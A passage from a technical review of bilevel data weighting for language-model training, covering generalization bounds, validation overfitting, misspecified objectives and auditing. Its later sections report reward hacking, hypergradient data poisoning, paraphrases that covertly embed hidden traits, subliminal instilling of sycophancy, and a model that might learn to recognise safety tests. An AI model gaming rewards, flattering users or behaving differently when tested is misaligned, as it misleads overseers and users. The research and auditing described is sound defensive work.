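The bound falls as $1/m$, faster than the $1/\sqrt m$ for plain search, so a larger validation set should be especially useful to an outer loop that uses hypergradients. But the bound also grows with the number of inner steps and quickly becomes too large to be informative. If $\eta\beta = 0.1$, the factor $(1+\eta\beta)^{2T_{\text{in}}}$ is 6.7 after 10 steps and about 190 million after 100. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Bao and colleagues derive bounds that grow more slowly for easier problems, as $T_{\text{in}}^2$ when the training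 loss is convex and not at all when it is strongly convex.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

Several conditions of the theorem do not match how developers train language models:

- The loss must have an upper limit. A language model's loss has none, because the model can give the correct word a probability close to zero.
- Every outer update must start from the same initial model. Warm-started methods keep the current model instead.
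- The outer loop must take plain gradient steps that shrink at least as fast as $1/t$, where $t$ counts the updates. Driss and colleagues use AdamW or updates based only on the sign of the hypergradient.
- The loss functions must be smooth. Many networks satisfy this, but a large $\beta$ makes the bound enormous.

The theorem also requires the validation and test data to come from the same distribution, so it gives no protection against a wrong objective.

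Ding, Lei and colleagues (2022) remove some of these conditions in *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem*. They analyse methods that keep updating the same model. They argue that restarting it each time is too inefficient for common use, and that the earlier analysis has technical flaws. For non-convex losses, their bound still falls as $1/m$, and it grows sublinearly with the number of inner steps and the number of outer steps.

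Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, also cover warm starts, and they don't require the loss to have an upper limit. They measure how far the learned parameters move on average when one validation example changes, instead of the largest possible change in loss. One version of their bound is tighter when the validation loss is close to zero, but this helps little with language models because some uncertainty about the next word always remains.

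For non-convex losses with several training steps per outer update, their bound includes a factor of $2^{T_{\text{out}}/2}$, which has 452 digits after 3,000 outer updates. A developer therefore cannot use any of these results to predict how large the gap will be for a particular language model, but can use them to choose what to vary in an experiment: the size of the validation set, the number of outer updates and the length of the inner runs.

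### Experiments on small models

Bao and colleagues tested these predictions by learning one weight for each of 2,000 MNIST images, half of them with wrong labels. The outer loop used 200 validation images, one for every ten weights. With long inner runs and many outer updates, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. With very few inner steps and outer updates, the model did not fit even the validation set well. When they lowered the training step size, overfitting took more inner steps, as the bound predicts.

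Random search over the weights did not overfit visibly, but its validation loss stayed clearly higher than the hypergradient method's, and its test loss was relatively poor. In a second task with about 200,000 settings, random search barely lowered the validation loss even after trying up to 10,000 candidates. With fewer settings, both methods fitted the validation set well, but the hypergradient method overfitted much more and had the worse test loss. Random search is therefore a serious alternative when there are only a few weights to choose.

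Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of task with 2,000 validation images and a warm-started model. With 32 training steps per outer update, the test error began to rise after about 3,000 outer updates, so overfitting can appear even with as many validation images as weights. With only 500 validation images and one training step per update, both the validation and the test error were higher. They take this as evidence that more validation data narrows the gap between the two errors, but both errors can rise without the gap widening.

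Using more inner steps can improve test accuracy on one dataset and reduce it on another. Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, learned a separate penalty for each coefficient of a linear classifier. On a heart-disease dataset with 100 training examples, increasing the number of inner steps from 64 to 256 lowered test accuracy from 82.0% to 71.2%. On a dataset with 6,000 examples, the same change raised accuracy from 90.6% to 95.5%. Checking the test loss is therefore more reliable than copying a setting from another project.

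### Averaging over repeated splits

Zhou and colleagues separate the error in a hypergradient into bias and variance. Bias comes from the method of calculation, such as stopping training early. Variance comes from which examples happen to be in the training and validation sets. For unrolling with $n$ training examples and a strongly convex training loss, they bound the variance by

$$2M^2\left(\frac{(1+L/\mu)^2}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

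where $M$ limits how fast the losses can change, $L$ limits how fast their gradients can change, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the training loss. More training steps reduce the bias but leave this bound unchanged. As with the convergence theorem for ScaleBiO, the guarantee disappears when $\mu$ approaches zero, as it does for large networks.

To reduce the variance, Zhou and colleagues split the data into training and validation sets in several ways and average the hypergradients from these splits. Their theorem divides the variance bound by the number of splits, $U$, but the proof treats the splits as independent even though they all come from the same dataset. Averaging reduces the variance caused by how the data is split, but not the variance caused by which data the developer collected.

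In the two-source example, suppose the developer has 32 trusted points and each split uses a random half of them for validation. The expected target loss is 0.5 with one split, 0.30 with five and 0.275 with ten, and it never falls below 0.25 however many splits are used. Five independent splits would give 0.1. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few splits, which agrees with the advice of Zhou and colleagues to use five or ten.

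Validating on all 32 points at once would also give 0.25, so repeated splits are useful mainly when the developer also needs to train on the same trusted examples.

In experiments where half the training labels were wrong and the outer loop learned a weight for each example, adding five splits to an existing method called VPBGD raised test accuracy from 85.1% to 87.6% for a linear classifier and from 91.8% to 93.2% for a small network. Adding splits to a second method raised accuracy by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Some of the gain may not come from averaging, because the splits also moved training examples that the model classified as clean into the validation set.

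Increasing the number of splits, $U$, did not always lower the test loss. On one small dataset the loss fell until $U$ reached 20 and then rose, and on another it fell up to 80 splits but was higher at 160. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase to growing bias.

### Measured gaps in reward models

Driss and colleagues' work on reward models provides evidence from much larger models, with about 500 million parameters. They plot validation and test loss throughout the outer loop but do not tabulate the gaps between them. The table compares what they report with the number of learned weights per validation example. In every row, each training example has its own weight.

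| Validation data | Training data | Weights per validation example | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | 45,000 human preferences | 15 | No overfitting noted |
| Difficult prompts | 60,000 human and 10,000 bot | 23 | Notable overfitting |
| Difficult prompts | 77,000 human | 26 | No overfitting noted |
| Difficult prompts | 100,000 human and 10,000 bot | 37 | Notable overfitting |
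| Difficult prompts | 155,577 human | 52 | Notable overfitting |
| STEM | 155,577 human | 23 | Validation and test loss follow similar trends |

Overfitting is more common towards the bottom of the rows for difficult prompts, so the ratio of weights to examples is a useful warning. It doesn't fully predict overfitting, since some runs with 23 weights per example overfit and others did not. One likely reason is that the runs differed in how much they could improve. With equal weights, the reward model was barely better than guessing on STEM, so real improvements could outweigh the noise. The difficult prompts came from the same platform as the training data, which probably left less to correct.

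The test sets also differ in how precisely they can measure a gap. For a model with about 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on the 547 difficult test prompts and less than 0.6 points on the much larger STEM test set.

### Testing on other tasks

Data-mixing papers often choose a mixture on one validation set and then report results on other tasks. These results are an imperfect check for overfitting. A mixture that improves performance on many unrelated tasks has probably not just fitted the random quirks of one sample, but the check can still miss overfitting or suggest it where there is none.

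Suppose the validation points in the two-source example happen to average 3, so the outer loop trains the model to $\theta = 3$ instead of 4. With fresh data from the same source, the developer would find an error of 0.5 in the target loss. The table shows what the developer would see on two other tasks.

| Model | Target loss | Loss on a task with its best $\theta$ at 2 | Loss on a task with its best $\theta$ at 6 |
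|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, $\theta = 5$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct weights, $\theta = 4$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Overfitted weights, $\theta = 3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The overfitted weights look best on one task, while even the correct weights look worse than equal weights on the other. Results on other tasks reflect both sampling error and differences between the tasks, so they cannot measure either separately.

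In *Domain2Vec*, Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on six mixtures of web text and a knowledge-focused dataset, then measured their losses on 20 validation sets. The ranking of the mixtures varied significantly between validation sets. It hardly changed with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

That agreement between sizes is good evidence for using small proxies, but it does not rule out overfitting. The small and large models used the same validation sets, so a chance feature of those sets could favour the same mixture at both sizes.

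*Domain2Vec* is unlikely to fit single examples because it describes each dataset by its shares of 260 categories, mostly topics. It can then choose the mixture whose shares best match those of the validation set. It estimates the shares from 1,000 documents, so the standard error for a category with a 10% share is at most about one percentage point. It improved downstream performance by an average of 2.83% with the same compute, which suggests that the chosen mixtures are useful beyond the validation set. Measuring overfitting would still require a second sample from the validation source.

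### Stopping early and staying close to equal weights

Even a small validation set contains some information, and the developer can use part of it without following it all the way. In the two-source example, let the outer loop start from equal weights and stop after moving $\theta$ a fraction $s$ of the way from 5 to the average of the validation points. The expected target loss is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(1-s)^2 + \frac{16\,s^2}{m}\right].$$

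With 16 validation points, it is best to stop halfway between equal weights and fully learned weights. The expected loss is then 0.25, half of what it would be at either end. With 1,600 points, it is best to stop 99% of the way to the fully learned weights.

A penalty for moving away from equal weights has the same effect. Adding $\rho(\theta - 5)^2/2$ to the outer objective gives $s = 1/(1+\rho)$. The best $\rho$ is $16/m$, so the penalty should weaken as the validation set grows. The starting point can be any sensible prior, such as the natural proportions in *Olmix*.

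Bao and colleagues tested a similar penalty on MNIST. Each data weight was a sigmoid of a learned number, and the penalty pulled those numbers towards zero, where all the weights are equal. This reduced overfitting in most cases, as did an ordinary penalty on the model's parameters, which makes the trained model less sensitive to the data weights. Using both penalties was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone, and too strong a penalty could make training unstable.

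In real projects, no formula gives the best stopping point or penalty, so the developer has to choose them on data that the outer loop has not used.

### A checking procedure

A developer can combine these remedies as follows:

1. Divide the trusted data into a validation set, a checkpoint-selection set and a test set before learning any weights. Remove near-duplicates that appear in more than one set or in the training data.
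2. Choose the size of the test set according to the smallest gain that matters. If two models differ in correctness on 20% of questions, it takes about 8,000 questions for a one-point gain to equal two standard errors.
3. Begin with few weights, such as one per source or a linear map from embeddings. Add more only if they improve the loss on the checkpoint-selection set.
4. Record the loss on the validation and checkpoint-selection sets after every outer update. Stop when the checkpoint loss stops improving, even if the validation loss is still falling.
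5. Learn the weights again from different random halves of the validation set. In the two-source example, the resulting values of $\theta$ would typically differ by about 2 with 16 points and by 0.2 with 1,600. If the halves give clearly different models, use fewer weights, a stronger penalty or more validation data.
6. Count how often the validation set influenced a decision, including outer updates, abandoned runs and changes of settings. Keep a similar count for the checkpoint-selection set.
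7. Use the test set once, after making every other choice. Report the final gap and the result for equal weights on the same examples.

The number of outer updates can be large. In one comparison by Driss and colleagues, the version that differentiated through full training runs made 15 outer updates, while the single-step version made 3,510. The count alone does not determine how much the weights overfit, since each single-step update could change only the weights of the examples in one batch, but it does indicate how heavily a project has relied on a small validation sample.

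If the developer changes the method after seeing the test result, the test set has become another validation set, and the next version needs a new test set. New validation examples also help during the outer loop. When they are plentiful, as they were for DataRater, each update can use examples that the weights have not yet been fitted to.

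## Checking whether the validation objective measures what is wanted

Enlarging the validation set reduces validation overfitting but not misspecification, in which the set represents the wrong goal. In the two-source example, the developer wants $\theta = 4$, but suppose the validation data centre on 6. The outer loop learns weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B, and training with these weights gives $\theta = 6$. The target loss is $(6-4)^2/2 = 2$, four times the loss with equal weights.

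With $m$ validation points and a standard deviation of 4, the expected target loss is $2 + 8/m$. Increasing $m$ from 16 to 1,600 lowers it from 2.5 to 2.005, but no amount of validation data brings it below 2. On a test set from the same source as the validation data, the learned weights beat equal weights by about 0.5, but their target loss is 1.5 higher than that of equal weights.

Better optimisation makes this mismatch more harmful. If the outer loop moves $\theta$ a fraction $s$ of the way from 5 to 6, the target loss is $(1+s)^2/2$, which is 1.125 if the loop stops halfway and 2 if it finishes.

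Not every wrong objective does harm, though. The table shows the target loss for three validation sets, each large enough to ignore sampling error.

| Centre of validation data | Learned weights (A, B) | Equal weights | Halfway | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 2 |

Learned weights beat equal weights when the centre is between 3 and 5. With a centre of 2, the outer loop starts in the right direction and then overshoots. Stopping early would help, but the developer needs some data about the real target to know when to stop.

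### When loss and accuracy disagree

Most outer loops minimise a loss, while the developer usually wants correct answers. The loss depends on how much probability the model gives the correct answer, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option gets the most. For example, a model with a loss of 2.0 on the right answer and 1.9 on a wrong one chooses the wrong one. If more training changes these losses to 2.5 and 3.0, the model chooses the right answer even though its loss on that answer has gone up.

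*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that an ordinary language model's benchmark scores kept improving after its validation loss had started to rise. The model had a billion parameters and was trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. An outer loop that minimised validation loss would have selected an earlier model with lower benchmark scores.

The trusted data can also contain text irrelevant to the benchmark. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text chosen by quality classifiers. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with two of the trusted sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on that set than no filtering.

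To find out why, they divided one trusted set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring tenth and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. The high-scoring text was closer to the ARC-Easy questions. Importance sampling, which tries to match the whole trusted set, achieved a lower loss on that set but did not provide this benefit. An outer loop that minimises the average loss on a trusted set probably has the same weakness. When the trusted set was ARC-Easy itself, loss and accuracy improved together.

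Other evidence favours validation loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve relating validation loss to benchmark results. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared 20 checkpoints of a code model and found that loss on task-specific validation sets tracked coding results better than loss on held-out training data did.

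Much of this agreement comes from comparing models that differ in size or amount of training, and both kinds of measure improve with scale. The relationship may be weaker in an outer loop, which compares models that differ only in their data and selects for low loss. The approach of Li and colleagues, who developed the capacity-aware formula for data mixtures, is more relevant. They warn that a single loss may not match benchmark accuracy, but they predicted accuracy on 14 benchmarks with low error by combining losses from more than 200 validation sets. The mixtures they chose this way also did well on a much larger model.

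A developer can also use accuracy itself as the outer objective. Calian and colleagues tried this for DataRater, estimating the hypergradient by testing slightly altered scorers, but they report no results.

### Narrow validation data

In another experiment, Calian and colleagues trained DataRater to select fine-tuning data, using human-curated conversations as the validation set. The scorer strongly favoured forums, podcasts and text from the question-and-answer site Quora. This fits the objective, since text that resembles conversation helps a model predict conversation. But curated conversations differ from most other text in format as well as quality, and training on text that matches them in either respect can lower the validation loss. A developer who wanted helpful answers could therefore end up selecting a lot of casual chat.

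Calian and colleagues do not report how a model trained on the selected data performed, so the choice may have been a good one. A simple check would be to score good and bad conversations alongside good and bad articles. If the scorer ranks bad conversations above good articles, it has mostly learned the format.

Narrow objectives were a problem before anyone used bilevel methods for language models. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), Gao found in 2021 that aggressive quality filtering could make GPT-style models worse on a wide range of tasks because the filter's objective represented those tasks poorly. Filtering C4 with DataRater slightly raised the loss on Wikipedia, which is a mild example of the same problem.

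Adding more validation sets does not always help, as the BLISS experiments with LAMBADA showed. Hao and colleagues suggest that LAMBADA alone gave a more coherent signal than the combined sets. A combined average hides which goals conflict, but separate results for each set would at least show this.

### Biased validation data

Calian and colleagues warn that DataRater could amplify biases in its validation data. If that data underrepresents a group of people, the scorer may learn to give low weight to text relevant to them, and models trained on the weighted data may treat them less fairly.

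The density ratio helps distinguish copying a bias from amplifying it. Suppose text in a regional dialect makes up 5% of the training data but only 1% of the validation data. Its ideal weight is 0.2, which copies the validation data's bias by reducing the dialect's share of the weighted training data to 1%. Discarding everything with a weight below 0.5 would then amplify the bias by removing the dialect entirely. This concern is realistic, since *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that quality classifiers can remove good text in dialect and colloquial language.

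The average validation loss would barely show the damage. If the loss on dialect text rose by 0.5, the average would rise by only 0.005, which is half the improvement that DataRater's filter achieved on C4. Developers therefore need to check the loss separately for each group that matters.

### Benchmarks as the target

Choosing data to improve benchmark scores avoids the mismatch between loss and accuracy, but the developer still has to decide which benchmarks matter. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoMixer, which the company used to choose the pretraining mixture for one of its coding models. AutoMixer works much like *Olmix*, and uses about 60 proxy models, each with roughly 500 million parameters, and more than 50 groups of datasets. It predicts scores for coding, mathematics, science, commonsense reasoning and general knowledge, and the penalty keeps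 the mixture close to a hand-designed one.

Poolside compared the two mixtures by training 3-billion-parameter models on 1.5 trillion tokens. The table gives relative changes, so a fall from 50.0% to 46.6% would count as −6.8%.

| Benchmark | Role | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Seven coding and mathematics tests | Targets | +15% to +54% |
| MMLU | Target | +5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Held out | +39% |
| APTBench | Held out | +35% |
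| BigCodeBench | Held out | +16% |
| ARC-Challenge | Commonsense | −6.8% |
| WinoGrande | Commonsense | −1.4% |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | −1.3% |
| PIQA | Commonsense | −0.9% |

The held-out gains are good evidence that AutoMixer did more than fit the quirks of its target benchmarks. But these tests mainly measure coding, so they provide little evidence about other abilities. A company that sells coding models may be able to accept small losses in commonsense reasoning. Accepting them in a general assistant would be a mistake, even though the optimiser had worked equally well. Poolside could make this judgement because it also reported tests on which the new mixture did worse.

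### Comparison with over-optimised reward models

The effects of optimising an imperfect objective have been studied for longer in work on reward models. As a language model learns to produce answers with higher reward scores, the real quality of its answers often rises at first and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much improvement a reward model can support. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the gain in true reward is at most

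$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and $K$ is how far the language model may move from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. $M$ is the number of human or simulated comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may reduce the true reward. The limit rises only slowly with more comparisons. If $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

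In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The best true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theory predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. No people judged the answers, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

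The number of comparisons is analogous to the size of the validation set, and $K$ to how far the outer loop moves the data weights. But the comparisons came from the true judge, so the law describes a reward model that improves with more data, which is closer to validation overfitting than to misspecification. If the judge's criterion is wrong, more comparisons only make the reward model fit that criterion more accurately.

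*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example closer to misspecification. Reinforcement learning raised a legal reasoning model's reward, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and it corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

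Accuracy fell early, from 50% to 33% on 84 held-out questions between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The divergence from the original model was still below 0.01. A penalty for moving far from a trusted starting point, like those in AutoMixer and *Olmix*, can therefore limit harm without preventing it. In the two-source example with validation data centred on 6, even the smallest step away from equal weights raises the target loss.

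Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train directly on preferences. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time. New validation data should help an outer loop similarly, but only if it comes from a better source.

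On the other hand, an inaccurate score can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to the true reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The same is true of the outer objective, which is why a target set of 60% A and 40% B gives the right weights in the two-source example. An error matters when it changes which data the outer loop upweights.

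### Whether data weights limit the damage

Data weights can only rebalance existing examples, whereas reinforcement learning can encourage any text the model can produce. In the two-source example, suppose a serious mistake puts the centre of the validation data at 100. Training directly on that data gives $\theta = 100$ and a target loss of 4,608. An outer loop that learns data weights cannot push $\theta$ above 10, where the target loss is 18.

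Restricting training to existing data protects much less when the pool is large and each example has its own weight. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports instilling sycophancy or misaligned behaviour by training on 25,000 preference pairs, selected unchanged from an existing collection of 740,000. The effects also appeared in models other than the one used to select the pairs. The selection method was not bilevel, but an outer loop with a weight for each pair could choose similar subsets.

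Limiting the weights offers more protection. If each source's weight had to stay between 0.45 and 0.55, the target loss could never exceed 1.125, whatever the validation data. The limit would also raise the lowest possible loss from zero to 0.125. Developers who doubt their objective should accept that increase. Weights for whole sources are much easier to limit this way than weights for single examples.

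### Harmful objectives and auditing by reading

The same techniques can optimize a harmful objective. Engstrom and colleagues used hypergradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%), which reduced an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack had reduced it by less than one percentage point. Because they changed the images themselves, the result does not measure how much harm reweighting alone could do, but it shows how much influence a small part of a dataset can have.

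Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a language model to write paraphrases of Wikipedia articles that would change another model in a chosen way. In one experiment, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases left a scannable QR code in its parameters. In a smaller version, which embedded the number 67, the paraphrases still looked ordinary. Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use such data to introduce specific biases or behaviours. These experiments also generated new text rather than reweighting existing text.

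Some objectives change the data in ways an auditor would notice at once. When Thrush and colleagues aimed to improve the second model's predictions of German, Spanish, French or Italian, the paraphrases changed into that language. But an auditor could read the paraphrases that carried the number 67 without finding anything wrong.

Reading a sample can reveal recognisable faults, but it cannot prove that a dataset is safe. If 2.5% of the examples are visibly bad, a random sample of 100 has a 92% chance of containing at least one. If the bad examples look normal, a larger sample does not help. An auditor also needs to know where the data came from and what objective was used to select it, and to test a model trained on it.

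Software may find patterns that readers miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a tool that searches for a written instruction that describes a dataset's effect. SALVE recovered instructions that reflected the hidden traits in the selected preference pairs. However, the researchers knew which traits to expect, so finding an unknown one could be harder.

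### When the risk matters for alignment

A validation set of safe answers shows what a model should do, but not why it should do it. One model may refuse a dangerous request because it has learned to avoid causing harm, and another because it has learned to recognise safety tests. If both models give the same probabilities to the validation answers, their validation losses are identical, so the outer loop does not favour data that produces the first model over data that produces the second. Validation examples from more varied situations can distinguish the two models only where their behaviour differs.

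The same applies to behaviour that the validation set does not test, such as the response to the hidden trigger in the backdoor example. Such behaviour can also get worse as a side effect of reweighting. Suppose source A contains the only examples that teach a model to admit uncertainty, and the validation set tests only coding. Moving weight from A to B could improve the coding score while making the model less likely to admit uncertainty, and the outer objective would not measure that change. Studies of safety filtering and reward models leave similar gaps when their validation data does not cover the behaviour that ultimately matters.

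A scorer like DataRater's becomes worth the compute when its scores are used to train several models, but then one badly chosen validation set could affect all of them. Comparing those models with one another would not expose the error, since they share it. A new model family therefore needs its own comparison with training on unweighted data, even if the scorer has worked well before.

The risk is much lower when the weights mainly remove corrupted text and the developer tests the resulting model broadly. It is highest when a narrow validation set is used as a proxy for good behaviour in general, especially if the outer loop can weight millions of examples separately.

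### Why a written objective can be easier to audit

Despite these risks, learned weights make the goal easier to inspect than hand curation does. Calian and colleagues argue that people should specify what they want at the end of training and let the outer loop find the data that achieves it. The specification consists of a validation set, a loss and any limits on the weights. A reviewer can examine all three, check whom or what they leave out, and repeat the process with a different validation set. With hand curation, the goal is often spread across many filters and individual decisions.

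Those decisions can also contain large mistakes. When Poolside replaced its older web filters with a new scoring system, it recovered about 34% of the high-quality documents that the old rules and classifiers had unintentionally excluded.

However, the effects of a simple rule, such as deleting lines without final punctuation, are easier to understand, even if its purpose is unclear. A 50-million-parameter scorer has a clear purpose, but the reasons for each score are not clear. Calian and colleagues therefore recommend auditing both the objective and the selected data before releasing a dataset. Good records also help with this. For example, Poolside's system can trace a piece of training text back through each processing step to its source document, so an auditor can find which step removed or favoured it.

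### Checks before relying on the weights

A developer can start by learning the weights separately with validation sets that come from different sources and share no examples. In the two-source example, two sets of 1,600 points centred on 4 and 6 would produce models that differ by about 2, or 14 standard errors. Sampling error could not explain that difference, so at least one set must have the wrong centre. Agreement between the models is less conclusive, because the sets may share a bias. It is most reassuring when different people built the sets for the same purpose.

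Tests outside the target should cover abilities that the weights are not supposed to change, as well as those they should improve. The developer should choose these tests, and the largest acceptable drop in performance on each, before seeing any results. For example, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used validation loss to choose its training recipes and ran no downstream benchmarks until the end of the project, so the benchmarks could not influence those choices.

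An audit should then compare the data the weights favour with the data they discard. Calian and colleagues did this for the Pile by plotting each source's scores, tracking how its share changed as they discarded more text, and printing examples with their scores and origins. The low-scoring examples included private security keys and passages written entirely in capitals. It helps to read text from just above and below the cutoff as well as from the extremes, and to hide the scores from the readers. Simple counts of length, language, dialect and topic can reveal patterns that are hard to see when reading one document at a time.

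The last check is a comparison with unweighted training, including training on a random selection of the same size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, selected 15,607 reasoning examples with well-structured answers from a pool of 62,562, and predicted that they would beat a random selection by more than two points. Training on the selected examples gave an average score of 69.5%, the same as training on the whole pool, while the random selection gave 69.0%. Smaller, more selective datasets had seemed better in earlier results, but those datasets came from different versions of the corpus.
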